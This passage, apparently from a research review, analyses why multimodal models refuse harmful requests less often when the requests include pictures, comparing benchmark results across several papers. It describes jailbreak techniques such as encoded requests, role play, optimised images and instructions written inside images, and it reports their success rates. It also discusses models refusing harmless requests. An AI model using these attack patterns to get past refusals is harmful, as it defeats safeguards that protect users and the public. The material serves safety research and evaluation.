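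The example is a weaker guide to pictures than it first appears, because most of the effect required an encoded reply as well as an encoded request. Wei and colleagues took this to mean that the words a model has already written help to trigger refusal, and that encoding the reply hides them. A user who sends a picture normally gets a reply in plain English, so the closer comparison is the test that encoded only the request. In that test, GPT-4 answered about three prompts out of 32, compared with one in plain English, and Claude answered none.

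They also found that Claude v1.3, which had probably been trained to refuse harmful role play, resisted every role-play attack they tried. It also refused a harmless request written in the same style. Yet at least one other kind of attack worked for each of the 32 prompts. If pictures work the same way, training on one kind of harmful picture will protect against that kind but not against others.

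Researchers soon applied the idea beyond text. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of jailbreaks, used the same two failure modes to explain attacks on multimodal models. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, looked for requests that models stop refusing when the form changes but the meaning doesn't. They found them in multi-turn conversations, sets of several images and translations. Long, Peng and colleagues, in *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, ran a similar test with language games, which change how a sentence is written but leave its meaning recoverable. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested whether attacks that a model resists one at a time succeed when combined.

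None of this establishes how far refusal extends beyond the inputs that safety training covered. Developers have claimed that safety training carries over between languages, and most of the adapted models from 2025 that Li and colleagues tested refused typed requests almost as often with a blank image as without one. The claim that refusal extends only as far as the inputs covered therefore has to allow for some spread to similar inputs. Experiments are needed to determine whether pictures are similar enough.

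### Differences between models of one design

If the design determines the size of the gap, models with the same basic design should have similar gaps. *CSR-Bench* allows a rough check. Its safety test has 1,087 items in which the picture and the typed words are each harmless alone but dangerous together. In one, a user who wants a strong mist for some vegetables asks whether to mix the pictured products in a sprayer. Gemini rewrote each picture and question as a single sentence to make the text-only version. GPT-5-Nano judged whether each reply was safe.

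The benchmark's difference is the score with pictures minus the score on text, so a negative number means that the model was less safe with pictures. These are the results for six of the thirteen models in the comparison:

| Model | Safe replies, text, % | Safe replies, with picture, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-9B | 50.0 | 36.2 | −13.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 54.6 | 43.0 | −11.6 |
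| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.8 | 38.9 | −8.9 |
| Qwen3VL-8B, reasoning variant | 66.4 | 58.9 | −7.5 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 70.5 | 70.3 | −0.2 |
| MiniCPM-4.5 | 40.2 | 44.9 | +4.7 |

All six models have an image encoder that feeds a language model. With this many items, sampling error is roughly 4 points either way, or less if a model tends to treat both versions of an item alike. The gaps for Ovis2.5-9B and Qwen3VL-8B differ by much more than that. This shared design therefore does not determine the size of the gap, and some other difference between the models must affect it.

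Safety training is only one possible explanation for the variation in gap size, because the models also differ in their language models, encoders, adaptation data and size. *CSR-Bench* does not report how much safety training each model received, or on what inputs. The variation is evidence against the claim that every model of this design has a large gap, but it cannot show that safety training produced the small gaps.

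The two Qwen variants make a closer comparison because they share a design and a size. The reasoning variant of the 8B model scored 4.1 points lower than the standard one on text and 11.4 points lower with pictures. In the 4B model, the reasoning variant scored 1.9 points higher on text and 4.8 points lower with pictures. The later training, or reasoning before answering, hurt safety more with pictures than on text. This fits the view that missing safety training causes the gap, although the difference may not come from safety examples.

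Two of the most favourable results are also less impressive than they first appear. MiniCPM-4.5 was safer with pictures than with text, but its text score was the lowest of the thirteen. Qwen3VL-8B had almost no gap on average, but when the picture was present its score rose by 26.4 points on requests for harmful instructions and by 16.6 on privacy leaks. Its score must therefore have fallen on the remaining category, hazards that the model should notice without prompting. It was also the worst of 16 models at answering harmless requests, with normal answers to 63.1% of them in the main results, though a second table in the paper gives 84.1%, so the size of the problem is uncertain. Some of its apparent safety with pictures probably comes from a general readiness to refuse.

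The test may exaggerate the gap in other models. The part of the benchmark built from existing datasets includes only items on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave an unsafe or doubtful reply to the picture version. This selection lowers the picture score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and perhaps the scores of similar models, with no matching selection on text. Gemini's rewritten sentences may also state a danger that the picture only implies. Someone who reads "mix bleach and vinegar in a sprayer" has less to work out than someone who sees two bottles.

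### The same request in two forms

*MMAligner*, published in August 2026, comes closer to testing paired prompts. It uses 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, each with a text-only version and one that combines text with a picture.

| Model | Refused as text, % | Refused with picture, % | Fall, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6 | 0.6 | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4 | 4.0 | 26.3 |
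| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0 | 49.8 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.2 | 49.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0 | 57.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0 | 46.9 | 22.1 |

The average fall for the four open models was 31.61 percentage points. The picture versions may be vaguer, so the models may answer them because they miss the harmful meaning. The researchers tried to rule this out in two ways.

First, they used GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash to judge whether the two versions of each request had the same intent. The two models rated 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs as matching. However, the instructions to the judges mention only the text part of the picture version. If the judges were not given the picture, they could not confirm that it carried the harmful meaning. In many cases, the text part asks only for the steps of "an activity" named in the image.

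In the second, more useful check, GPT-5.4-mini graded how well the open models' answers addressed the original text request when they did not refuse. On average, 61% of these answers addressed it fully, 31% addressed it in part and 7% were off topic, so most of the models had evidently understood the request. The evidence is weaker for LLaVA-NeXT, with only 25% full answers and 69% partial ones. Those rates are exact multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that GPT-5.4-mini graded a small sample of LLaVA-NeXT's answers.

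The 31.61-point fall in the refusal rate is a rough estimate, because the results for the untreated models change in a later part of the paper. That part uses 772 of the same 972 requests, and LLaVA refuses 25.4% of the picture versions, compared with 0.6% earlier. LLaVA refused only six requests in the full set, so it could not have refused almost 200 in a subset unless the scoring or the set-up changed. Qwen2.5-VL's rate fell from 49.8% to 36.5%. The direction of the effect is still fairly secure, since all six models refused less often with pictures in the first comparison.

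### Whether refusal is missing or inactive

The training view predicts this kind of gap in models with little safety training on pictures. In its simplest form, it also implies that these models have no working refusal mechanism for pictures, because nobody trained one. *MMAligner* includes an experiment on this point.

The researchers used text to find a refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations that makes refusal more likely when strengthened. They then gave each open model 50 harmless requests with pictures and shifted its activations along that direction. The models refused between 68% and 92% of these requests. Shifts of the same size in the opposite direction, or at right angles to the refusal direction, produced refusals in at most 18% of cases. A refusal mechanism learned from text therefore still works when a picture is present, if something activates it.

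Harmful pictures often don't move the model's internal state far enough to trigger a refusal. The researchers estimated how far the state has to move along the direction before the model switches from answering to refusing, and counted how many harmful requests moved it that far without intervention. For Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of the typed versions did, compared with 42.6% of the versions with pictures. For Llama-3.2-Vision, the shares were 89.0% and 51.9%. They concluded that the models can still refuse, and that the failure comes from how they represent the picture.

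Their conclusion rules out the simplest version of the training view but is compatible with a better one. Safety training on text teaches a model how to refuse, but it does not necessarily teach the model to connect a harmful picture with refusal. Training on harmful pictures could teach that connection.

### Strengthening text refusals on pictures and video

If text training has already built most of what a model needs to refuse harmful pictures, it may be possible to improve those refusals without using any such pictures. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, from June 2026, describes a method called Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), which changes a model's internal activations while it runs and needs no further training.

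The method starts from two sets of 100 typed requests, one harmful and one ordinary. The refusal direction d is the average state for harmful requests that the model refused minus the average state for ordinary ones that it answered. A first attempt simply exaggerated whatever tendency each new input showed:

h* = h + α · (h · d) · d

Here h is the internal state, d has length 1 and α sets the strength. Each state moves further in the direction it already leans, whether towards refusal or away from it.

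When three models had to caption harmful and harmless pictures, this made them refuse harmful ones more often at most layers. It also caused heavy over-refusal. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the model refused 96.4% of harmless pictures. The reason was that pictures in general, harmful or not, produced states that pointed along the refusal direction. (Zou and colleagues found that pictures moved LLaVA-1.5 towards the states of harmless text, so the effect of a picture seems to vary with the model or the way of measuring it.)

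MARS corrects for this by subtracting the average state produced by 128 images of random colours, which have no subject. The remainder should reflect the picture's content rather than the presence of a picture. At one chosen layer, the method then pushes only the states that still lean towards refusal, and it limits the push so that they stay close to states that text produces.

| Model | Harmful pictures refused, before, % | Harmful pictures refused, MARS, % | Harmless pictures refused, MARS, % | Harmless pictures refused, MARS without the subtraction, % |
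|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 7.3 | 99.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 10.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 2.2 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.6 | 5.3 |

Before treatment, the models refused at most 0.5% of harmless pictures, so MARS still adds some over-refusal, most of all in InternVL3.5. Accuracy on two tests of university-level questions with images hardly changed in four of the models, but Qwen3.5 had a serious loss, dropping from 50.8% to 38.2% on one test and from 35.6% to 24.5% on the other. The refusal figures also need careful interpretation. The task was to caption a picture, and describing a violent scene is not always wrong, so a low refusal rate before treatment is not necessarily a failure. The researchers also counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry".

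The method also worked on video, again without any harmful video in its preparation. On a benchmark that pairs unsafe videos with innocent-sounding requests, refusals rose from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL, from 26.2% to 78.2% in Qwen3.5 and from 28.8% to 69.2% in Molmo2. In InternVL3.5, they rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%.

These gains are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the training view. If refusals learned from text had no bearing on pictures, a direction taken from text should not separate harmful pictures from harmless ones, but it did after the subtraction. The models must therefore have linked harmful content in pictures to refusal to some extent, though often too weakly to change the answer. InternVL3.5 is a partial exception. SASA, a competing method trained on harmful multimodal data, raised the model's refusals of video requests to 76.9%, compared with 11.9% for MARS. On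 Qwen3-VL, MARS reached 88.2% and SASA 40.3%.

Another result in the same paper fits the training view better. The researchers showed five models harmful pictures from a benchmark called HADES, first with a harmful typed instruction and then with a neutral one asking how to perform the activity shown. Refusals fell from 89.4% to 17.2% in Molmo2, from 85.7% to 17.9% in Gemma 3 and from 94.7% to 62.0% in Qwen3-VL. Both tests included a picture, so the presence of a picture did not itself stop the models from refusing. They mostly refused because of harmful words, as one would expect if their safety training had mainly used harmful text. When the researchers applied MARS to the neutral instruction, refusals rose to 59.2% in Gemma 3 and to between 88% and 99.5% in the other four models.

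### From remedy to cause

The most persuasive evidence for the training view is that safety training on pictures works. Adding such examples cut successful picture attacks from 96.2% to 3.1% in the experiments of Lee and colleagues. *MMAligner* used only 200 requests from MM-SafetyBench to train four models, and compared its method with simpler ones on the remaining 772:

| Treatment | Average refusal of harmful requests with pictures, % |
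|---|---|
| None | 38.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the 200 requests | 67.3 |
| Fine-tuning only the connector between encoder and language model | 70.8 |
| *MMAligner*'s method | 99.8 |

That last method trains the model to move harmful picture inputs past the point where it starts to refuse, while keeping harmless inputs where they were. Accuracy on a general image-understanding test fell by only about 1%. On SaLAD, a separate set of everyday hazards, refusals rose from 23.8% to 75.0%. This improvement, though large, was smaller than on requests like those in the training data, as mismatched generalisation predicts.

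If safety training removes the gap, this shows that developers can fix the problem that way, but not that a lack of training caused it. Defenders of the attachment view can argue that the training may patch a fault the design created, just as spectacles correct short sight that has some other cause. The training's success also doesn't show whether another design would have needed it.

The same objection applies to the attachment view, since much of its evidence comes from remedies such as CMRM and ReGap, which move picture inputs closer to text. Neither remedy proves that the distance between pictures and text originally caused the safety gap.

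Fine-tuning only the connector, with the language model and the encoder frozen, nearly doubled the refusal rate. This result can support both explanations about equally. The training may have repaired a faulty connector, but it also used harmful pictures paired with refusals, which are the examples that were missing according to the training view. Fine-tuning also lowered the score on the general test of image understanding by about 10%, so it did more than repair the connector.

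When the researchers fine-tuned their repaired models on 1,000 ordinary image instructions from LLaVA's training data, the average refusal rate dropped to 83.0%. For the models repaired by ordinary fine-tuning, it dropped to 44.3%. This fragility does not show that refusals of requests with pictures are a patch over a design fault, because refusals of typed requests also weaken when a text model is trained on harmless data.

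Both explanations may be true of the same model. A gap exists only when refusals learned from text do not fully carry over to images and no later training corrects this, so removing either condition would remove the gap. The dispute is over whether the first condition comes from attaching an encoder or would hold in any model that learned to refuse from text.

Deciding between the two explanations requires giving the same safety training to models of different designs. If an adapter-based model and an early-fusion model both learned to refuse from the same text and only the first had a gap, attachment would be the better explanation. If their gaps were about equal, missing safety training would be the better explanation. A second test would count how many harmful pictures each model's safety training must include before its gap closes. If attachment causes the gap, the adapter-based model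 should need more. Neither *MMAligner* nor the work on MARS makes this comparison, because both start from finished models with different histories of safety training.

### What the view predicts for native models

A natively multimodal model has no separate encoder, but if its safety training used only text, it should still have a refusal gap about as large as that of an adapter-based model with the same safety training.

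The view also predicts that the gap will vary within a single model, depending on what its safety training covered. A model trained to refuse harmful photographs but not harmful recordings should have a small gap for photographs and a larger one for speech, even if the same network processed both from the start of training. Similarly, safety training on images of written text may do little for scenes without words. The attachment view gives no reason to expect the gap to follow the safety data so closely.

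As with GPT-4 and Base64, a native model that understands pictures or speech unusually well may be less safe until its safety training catches up. If missing safety training causes the gap, changing that training should also change the size of the gap, even when the model's design stays the same. Comparing successive generations of a family such as Gemma might show whether this happens.

Some early figures are compatible with these predictions. Qwen3.5, which its developers present as a step towards "native multimodal agents", refused 96.5% of HADES pictures when they came with a harmful instruction and 65.3% when they came with a neutral one. This 31.2-point drop is close to Qwen3-VL's 32.7. In *MMAligner*'s comparison, Gemini-3-Flash's refusal rate was 22.1 points lower for requests with pictures, and Google describes the larger Gemini 3 Pro as natively multimodal. Neither case is a proper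 test, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of the safety training used pictures.

The training view can be tested only when someone knows what a model's safety training contained. Otherwise, a defender can explain a gap by saying the model had too little safety training on pictures, and the absence of a gap by saying it had enough. The clearest refutation would be a native model with documented, text-only safety training that refuses harmful pictures as reliably as harmful text, while an adapter-based model with the same training does not.

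## The view that joint training has a safety cost of its own, and what open models show

Joint pretraining helps safety according to the attachment view and is roughly neutral according to the training view. A third view is that it harms safety, because a single network that has to learn images as well as text, and sometimes produce both, may refuse less reliably than a text-only model with the same safety training.

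That damage should also affect responses to typed requests, so the refusal gap alone cannot test this view. A better test is to compare a jointly trained model with a text-only one on the same typed requests.

In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case that joint training makes models less safe. They tested 16 models on the Uni-SafeBench benchmark and concluded that merging image understanding with image generation tends to weaken safety. However, most of the merged models began as finished language models, so the results are limited evidence about training on several input types from the start.

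### Unified and native models

A unified model, which generates images as well as understanding them, need not be natively multimodal, and a native model need not be unified:

| Model | Starting point | Native | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Vicuna, a finished chat model | No | No |
| Gemma 4 12B | Joint pretraining, with no encoder | Yes | No |
| Bagel, Tar-7B, Show-o2 | A finished Qwen language model | No | Yes |
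| Janus-Pro | DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base, a finished language model | No | Yes |
| Chameleon, Emu3 | Joint pretraining from scratch | Yes | Yes |

Peng and colleagues define unification as extending an initial model, usually one built from a language model, until it can both understand and generate. Bagel, Tar-7B, Show-o2 and Janus-Pro went through this process, but Chameleon and Emu3 did not, because neither had an earlier text-only version whose safety it could lose.

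The names developers give their models obscure this difference. The title of the Show-o2 paper calls the model "native unified", although Show-o2 starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model that had already learned to refuse harmful requests.

Joint training from scratch could plausibly affect safety through an imbalance between text and images in the training data. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a review of training methods, cites a warning from Chameleon's documentation that an early-fusion model trained on an unbalanced mixture can learn patterns that distort what it generates. The review adds that fine-tuning data is far smaller than pretraining data and mostly text, so developers have to restore the balance deliberately. It discusses the imbalance as a problem for output quality. If safety examples are also mostly text, the same imbalance could weaken refusals, but that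 would support the training view at least as much as the joint-training view.

### How Uni-SafeBench scores a model

Uni-SafeBench contains 2,939 harmful requests in seven tasks:

| Task | Requests | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Typed request for harmful text | 630 | AdvBench |
| Harmful question about a harmful picture | 455 | VLGuard |
| Harmless question about a harmful picture | 467 | HADES |
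| Harmful question with a harmless picture | 454 | VLSafe |
| Question and picture that are harmful only together | 314 | SIUO |
| Typed request for a harmful picture | 390 | T2ISafety |
| Instruction to edit a picture in a harmful way | 229 | New material |

An automated judge, Uni-Judger, scores the replies using Qwen3-VL-8B. It first writes a short summary of the user's goal, then assesses each reply twice. In the contextual assessment, it considers the reply together with that summary and labels it safe, unsafe or a refusal. In the intrinsic assessment, it considers the reply alone and labels it safe or unsafe.

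The two assessments catch different failures. Advice to open a panel and disconnect a wire looks harmless until the judge knows that the picture shows high-voltage equipment. A graphic description of an injury may be unsafe by itself, even if the user had an innocent reason for asking. The Both-Safe score is the share of replies that pass both assessments. A refusal counts as a pass in the contextual assessment.

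A reply can therefore pass Both-Safe without being a refusal. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 98.1% on typed requests, although the judge labelled only 27.3% of its replies as refusals. A model that misunderstands a harmful request can also pass, and so appear safe, if the content of its reply is harmless.

Uni-Judger agreed with human annotators on 94.4% of contextual labels and 93.7% of intrinsic ones. Peng and colleagues also rescored the replies with a much larger judge, Qwen3-VL-235B. On typed requests for text, the share of replies labelled unsafe in context barely changed, from 21.7% to 22.2%. On harmful questions about harmful pictures, the share rose from 31.4% to 42.0%. Uni-Judger may therefore be too lenient on some replies to pictures, and a stricter judge could widen the gap between text and picture scores.

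### Scores on text and on pictures

The scores below come from the typed requests for harmful text and the harmless questions about harmful pictures. The last column shows accuracy on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of ordinary image understanding.

| Model | Safety-trained | Both-Safe, harmful text, % | Both-Safe, harmful picture, % | Usefulness on images, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Yes | 99.8 | 98.9 | 24.5 |
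| Emu3 | No | 17.3 | 22.1 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | 98.7 | 89.7 | 84.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat | Yes | 97.8 | 83.3 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B-Base | No | 64.8 | 33.4 | 49.0 |
| Janus-Pro | No | 63.5 | 32.3 | 66.7 |

(Peng and colleagues mark the models with explicit safety training. Qwen2.5-VL and the two DeepSeek-VL models understand images but do not generate them.)

The typed requests come from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and the picture requests come from HADES. The prompts are not paired and differ in subject, wording and difficulty, so subtracting one column from the other does not give a refusal gap.

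Other scores from the same benchmark show that changing the set of requests can move Both-Safe by about 30 points while refusals hardly change. Emu3 scored 53.8% on harmful questions about harmful pictures and 22.1% on harmless questions about harmful pictures. Peng and colleagues found this pattern in most unified models and suggested that harmful words trigger leftover safety behaviour more effectively than harmful pictures do. That cannot be the main explanation for Emu3, which refused only 2.0% of the first set and 1.1% of the second. Nearly all of the 32-point difference must come from replies that were harmless without being refusals.

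Very large differences are still informative. Chameleon is near 100% in both columns and Emu3 is near 20% in both, although both are early-fusion models trained from scratch. Early fusion therefore does not determine how safe a model is.

### Why Chameleon scores so high

Meta included safety among the categories of Chameleon's supervised fine-tuning, then tested the model on 20,000 crowd-sourced prompts and in 445 sessions where testers tried to provoke harmful output, some lasting several turns. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark of unified models, summarises this process.

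The text score disproves the strongest version of the joint-training view. A model trained on text and images together from scratch can still handle harmful typed requests about as safely as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 98.1%. Rando and colleagues, using different prompts and a different judge, also found few unsafe replies to plain typed requests.

Chameleon's accuracy on MMBench, a test with pictures, was 24.5%, about what guessing would give on questions with four options. It did much better on MMLU, a text test of general knowledge, where its 50.8% was close to the 51.5% of DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. The model could evidently answer questions, but it did poorly when they included a picture.

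Peng and colleagues attribute this to indiscriminate refusal, and their other results support that explanation. Chameleon refused 93.0% of the requests in which the question and picture are harmful only in combination. Qwen2.5-VL refused 0.6% of the same requests and still had a Both-Safe score of 92.4%, so a model can answer most of them safely without refusing. Chameleon also refused 94.4% of harmless questions about harmful pictures.

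An inability to read pictures could also contribute. The benchmark does not measure how often models refuse harmless requests, so its usefulness score does not show whether a model refused to answer or was unable to. The design does not prevent image understanding. *Emu3* (2024), the report on the other early-fusion model, lists a score of 69.6% for a 34-billion-parameter Chameleon on VQAv2, a test of everyday questions about photographs, compared with 78.5% for LLaVA-1.5.

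Chameleon's small difference between text and pictures is therefore weak evidence that its text refusals carry over to pictures. A model that refuses nearly every request with a picture will have the same small difference. Chameleon's safety training may also have included pictures, but Lee, Cho and colleagues don't specify this in their summary. If the safety examples were all text, the refusals of pictures would be evidence of transfer between inputs, as the attachment view predicts for an early-fusion model. If they included pictures, the training view would explain the result just as well.

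Rando and colleagues showed that specially optimised images can defeat Chameleon's refusals. They also found that a defence trained only on text carried over to images. This transfer fits the idea that joint training gives text and images a common internal form, but it is not unique to early fusion. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* found that refusal directions taken from text also work on images in models with separate encoders.

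### Why Emu3 scores so low

Emu3, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is native as well as unified. It has 8 billion parameters and follows the general architecture of Llama 2, but according to its own report, its developers trained it from scratch on text, images and video without any pretrained language model. Uni-SafeBench lists its backbone, the language model underneath, as "Llama-8B", which suggests, contrary to that report, that Emu3 began as one of Meta's Llama models.

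It turns pictures into tokens much as Chameleon does. A separately trained tokenizer represents a 512-by-512-pixel image as 4,096 codes from a codebook of 32,768 entries. Each code carries 15 bits, so the network receives about 7.7 kilobytes per picture, more than four times as much as Chameleon. Pretraining had two stages, the first on text and images and the second with video added. The objective throughout was to predict the next token, of whatever kind. Because pictures produce so many tokens, the developers gave errors on visual tokens half the weight of errors on text:

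loss = text loss + 0.5 · visual loss

After pretraining, they trained the model separately for making pictures and for answering questions. For pictures, they fine-tuned it on high-quality images and video and then on human preferences, with three people judging each result for visual appeal and fit to the prompt. For questions, they trained it on image-understanding data mixed with plain text, then on question-and-answer pairs to teach it to follow instructions about images. None of these steps involved refusals or harmful requests.

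Emu3 scored as one would expect of a model that nobody taught to refuse. The judge recorded refusals in 2.1% of its replies to harmful text and 1.1% of its replies to questions about harmful pictures. Emu3 had no text safety that joint training could damage or that could carry over to pictures. It scored 4.8 points better on pictures than on text, but that difference is at the edge of sampling error, and the text and picture tests used different requests.

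Models without safety training evidently vary widely in their scores on harmful text, perhaps because some learned refusals from examples in their ordinary training text. DeepSeek-VL-Base scored 64.8%, while Emu3 scored 17.3%. Joint training might explain part of that difference, but JanusFlow, a unified model built on a small DeepSeek language model, scored 16.2% without native training. Emu3's score falls between those of the other two models.

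Its successor, *Emu3.5* (2025), is no better as a test. The report divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and an adaptation based on discrete diffusion, and none of the headings in that part is about safety.

### Models built on finished language models

The main evidence for a cost of unification comes from models that started as text models. Peng and colleagues compare several with the language models they started from, using typed requests only:

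| Starting model | Both-Safe before, % | Unified model | Both-Safe after, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 96.5 | Tar-1.5B | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 96.5 | Harmon | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.1 | Show-o2 | 89.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.1 | Tar-7B | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.1 | Bagel | 51.4 |

Every model became less safe, even though the inputs contained no images that could have confused it. The losses are too large to be explained by errors in the judge, which was most consistent on this task. They are good evidence that turning a safe language model into a unified one can damage its refusals.

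The cause is harder to identify. The three larger models had the same starting point and all learned to generate pictures, but their losses ranged from 8.7 to 46.7 points. Some other factor, such as the training data, the architecture or the amount of further training, must account for much of the damage. Peng and colleagues note that unified models generally receive no safety training after unification, and they do not claim to have isolated a single cause. They conclude that unification can reduce safety if developers do nothing to preserve it.

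Continued training on harmless text alone can weaken a chat model's refusals, so part of the loss of refusals in Bagel or Tar might have occurred even without training on image generation. To measure how much combining understanding and generation adds to the loss, researchers would have to train a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for just as long on understanding tasks alone.

The DeepSeek models come closer to such a comparison. Peng and colleagues report that Janus-Pro scored 63.5% on harmful text and DeepSeek-VL-Chat scored 97.8%, and they treat the difference as a sign that unification makes a model less safe. Both models are built on the language model DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base, but only DeepSeek-VL-Chat received safety training.

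DeepSeek-VL-Base is a fairer match for Janus-Pro. It has the same underlying language model, no safety training and no ability to generate pictures. It scored 64.8% on harmful text and 33.4% on harmful pictures, and Janus-Pro scored about one point lower on each. On these two tasks, whether a model had safety training can account for nearly all of the difference that Peng and colleagues attribute to unification.

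Joint training may still reduce safety by a smaller amount. On harmful questions paired with harmless pictures, Janus-Pro scored 46.0% and DeepSeek-VL-Base scored 61.0%. The two models also differ in their training data and in how they encode images, so image generation may not be the reason for the difference in scores.

None of these models provides evidence about native training, because all of them learned language first and images later. Bagel's loss of safety came from changing a finished model's weights, much like the losses from vision-language adaptation. If anything, it supports the attachment view's claim about altered weights.

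### The first word of the reply

Peng and colleagues also looked for a mechanism. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and two of its unified descendants 630 harmful text prompts and examined the probabilities each model assigned to the first token of its reply. The first token matters because a reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

They used four measures. Entropy is low when most of the probability is on one token and higher when it is spread over many. The top probability is that of the most likely token. Refusal mass is the total probability of tokens that typically open a refusal. The refusal margin is positive when those tokens are more likely than the alternatives and negative when they are less likely.

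| Model | Entropy | Top probability | Refusal mass | Refusal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.097 | 0.971 | 0.942 | +7.5 |
| Tar-7B | 0.537 | 0.857 | 0.173 | −6.4 |
| Bagel | 2.880 | 0.287 | 0.00002 | −11.9 |

The original model is nearly always more likely to open with a refusal than not. In Tar-7B, refusal openings have become much less likely than other openings, and in Bagel they have almost disappeared. The prompts contain no pictures, so failure to understand an image cannot explain the change.

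Peng and colleagues suggest that unification creates a tension between precise safety responses and the varied output that generation requires, which would make the first-token probabilities flatter. This fits Bagel well but Tar-7B less well, because Tar-7B still gives its most likely first token a probability of 0.857. Tar-7B has mainly shifted towards first tokens that don't begin a refusal, and any further training that taught it to answer readily could have caused that.

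They also noticed that Tar-7B sometimes outputs image-related tokens during text-only tasks. This may be a sign that learning to generate images interferes with text, though they present it only as suggestive.

The measure is a rough guide to behaviour. For Qwen2.5-7B, tokens that open refusals received 94.2% of the probability, yet Uni-Judger classed only 27.3% of the model's replies to typed requests as refusals. Either the list of refusal tokens includes words that also begin other replies, or the judge labelled many refusals as safe rather than as refusals.

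The test omitted the models that would have been most useful for identifying the cause. Qwen2.5-VL was trained to understand images but not to generate them, so its first-token probabilities could have shown whether learning to generate images weakens refusals further. Chameleon could have shown whether a jointly trained network can be as strongly inclined to refuse as a text model. Without them, the test describes only how refusals weaken in two altered language models.

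### A cost on the output side

Unification adds one clear risk, because a model that can make pictures can make harmful ones. Peng and colleagues gave open unified models typed requests for harmful pictures, and none of the models refused any of them. Their Both-Safe scores on this task ranged from about 64% to 76%. Peng and colleagues attribute the lack of refusals to the models' separate generation pipeline, which turns a prompt into a picture without a natural point at which to decline. They did not include Chameleon in this comparison because its image generation was unavailable.

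Lee, Cho and colleagues found the same weakness in stronger models. GPT-5 had an attack success rate of 26.4% on typed requests for harmful pictures and 6.2% on those for harmful text. For Bagel, the figures were 66.8% and 54.5%. The comparison is loose because the two sets of requests have different targets. Still, every open model that performed both tasks did worse on pictures except Nexus-GEN, whose two rates were nearly equal.

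This is a gap between kinds of output, so it does not explain why a model would refuse a harmful request in text but answer the same request when it arrives as an image.

### The same words typed and drawn

*UniSAFE* also contains paired prompts, which Uni-SafeBench lacks. Lee, Cho and colleagues wrote 1,226 text instructions that would produce harmful content if followed. They gave each model every instruction as typed text and then as an image of the same words on a white background. A panel of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B) scored each reply from 0 to 3, where 0 is a refusal, 1 is a harmless answer, and 2 or 3 is a harmful one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the models tested, so it helped judge its own replies.

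| Model | Attack success, typed, % | Attack success, image of the same words, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.4 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.7 | 47.3 |
| BLIP3-o | 47.7 | 47.5 |
| Bagel | 54.5 | 46.1 |
| Janus-Pro | 50.3 | 22.6 |
| Show-o2 | 54.1 | 13.2 |
| Show-o | 15.5 | 0.0 |

In all thirteen models that performed both tasks, the image version produced fewer harmful answers than the typed version. This reverses the usual gap, but it does not mean that images made the models more cautious.

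Show-o, a small unified model, produced no harmful answers to the images, and its average score was exactly 1.00. Since a refusal scores 0, the model must have answered essentially every image with something harmless, probably because it could not read the words. Harmful answers from Janus-Pro and Show-o2 also became much rarer while their average scores stayed above 1, so they may have had the same problem to a lesser degree.

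For Qwen2.5-VL and BLIP3-o, the two rates differ by less than 2 points. If these models read the words in the image, they were almost equally safe whether the instruction came as text or as a picture. This agrees with the small effect Li and colleagues found for harmful words in images in several newer models.

*UniSAFE* also complicates the claim that unification makes models less safe. On Uni-SafeBench's typed requests, the safety-trained Qwen2.5-VL scored 98.7% for safety and the unified Bagel 51.4%. On *UniSAFE*, whose requests look like innocent tasks such as translating or summarising something, their attack success rates were much closer, at 48.7% and 54.5%. Unification seems to have made Bagel much less likely to refuse blunt requests, but to have made less difference on disguised ones, which Qwen2.5-VL also handled poorly.

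Lee, Cho and colleagues did not test Chameleon or Emu3, so the two open early-fusion models have no results on these paired prompts.

### Newer open models called natively multimodal

The most recent results by input type come from the four models that Li and colleagues class as natively multimodal. These results include how often each model refuses harmful text without a picture, which allows a direct check of the joint-training view.

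| Model | Harmful text alone, % refused | With a blank image, % refused | With a harmful picture, % refused | Neutral text with an image of harmful words, % refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking variant | 98.5 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 93.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
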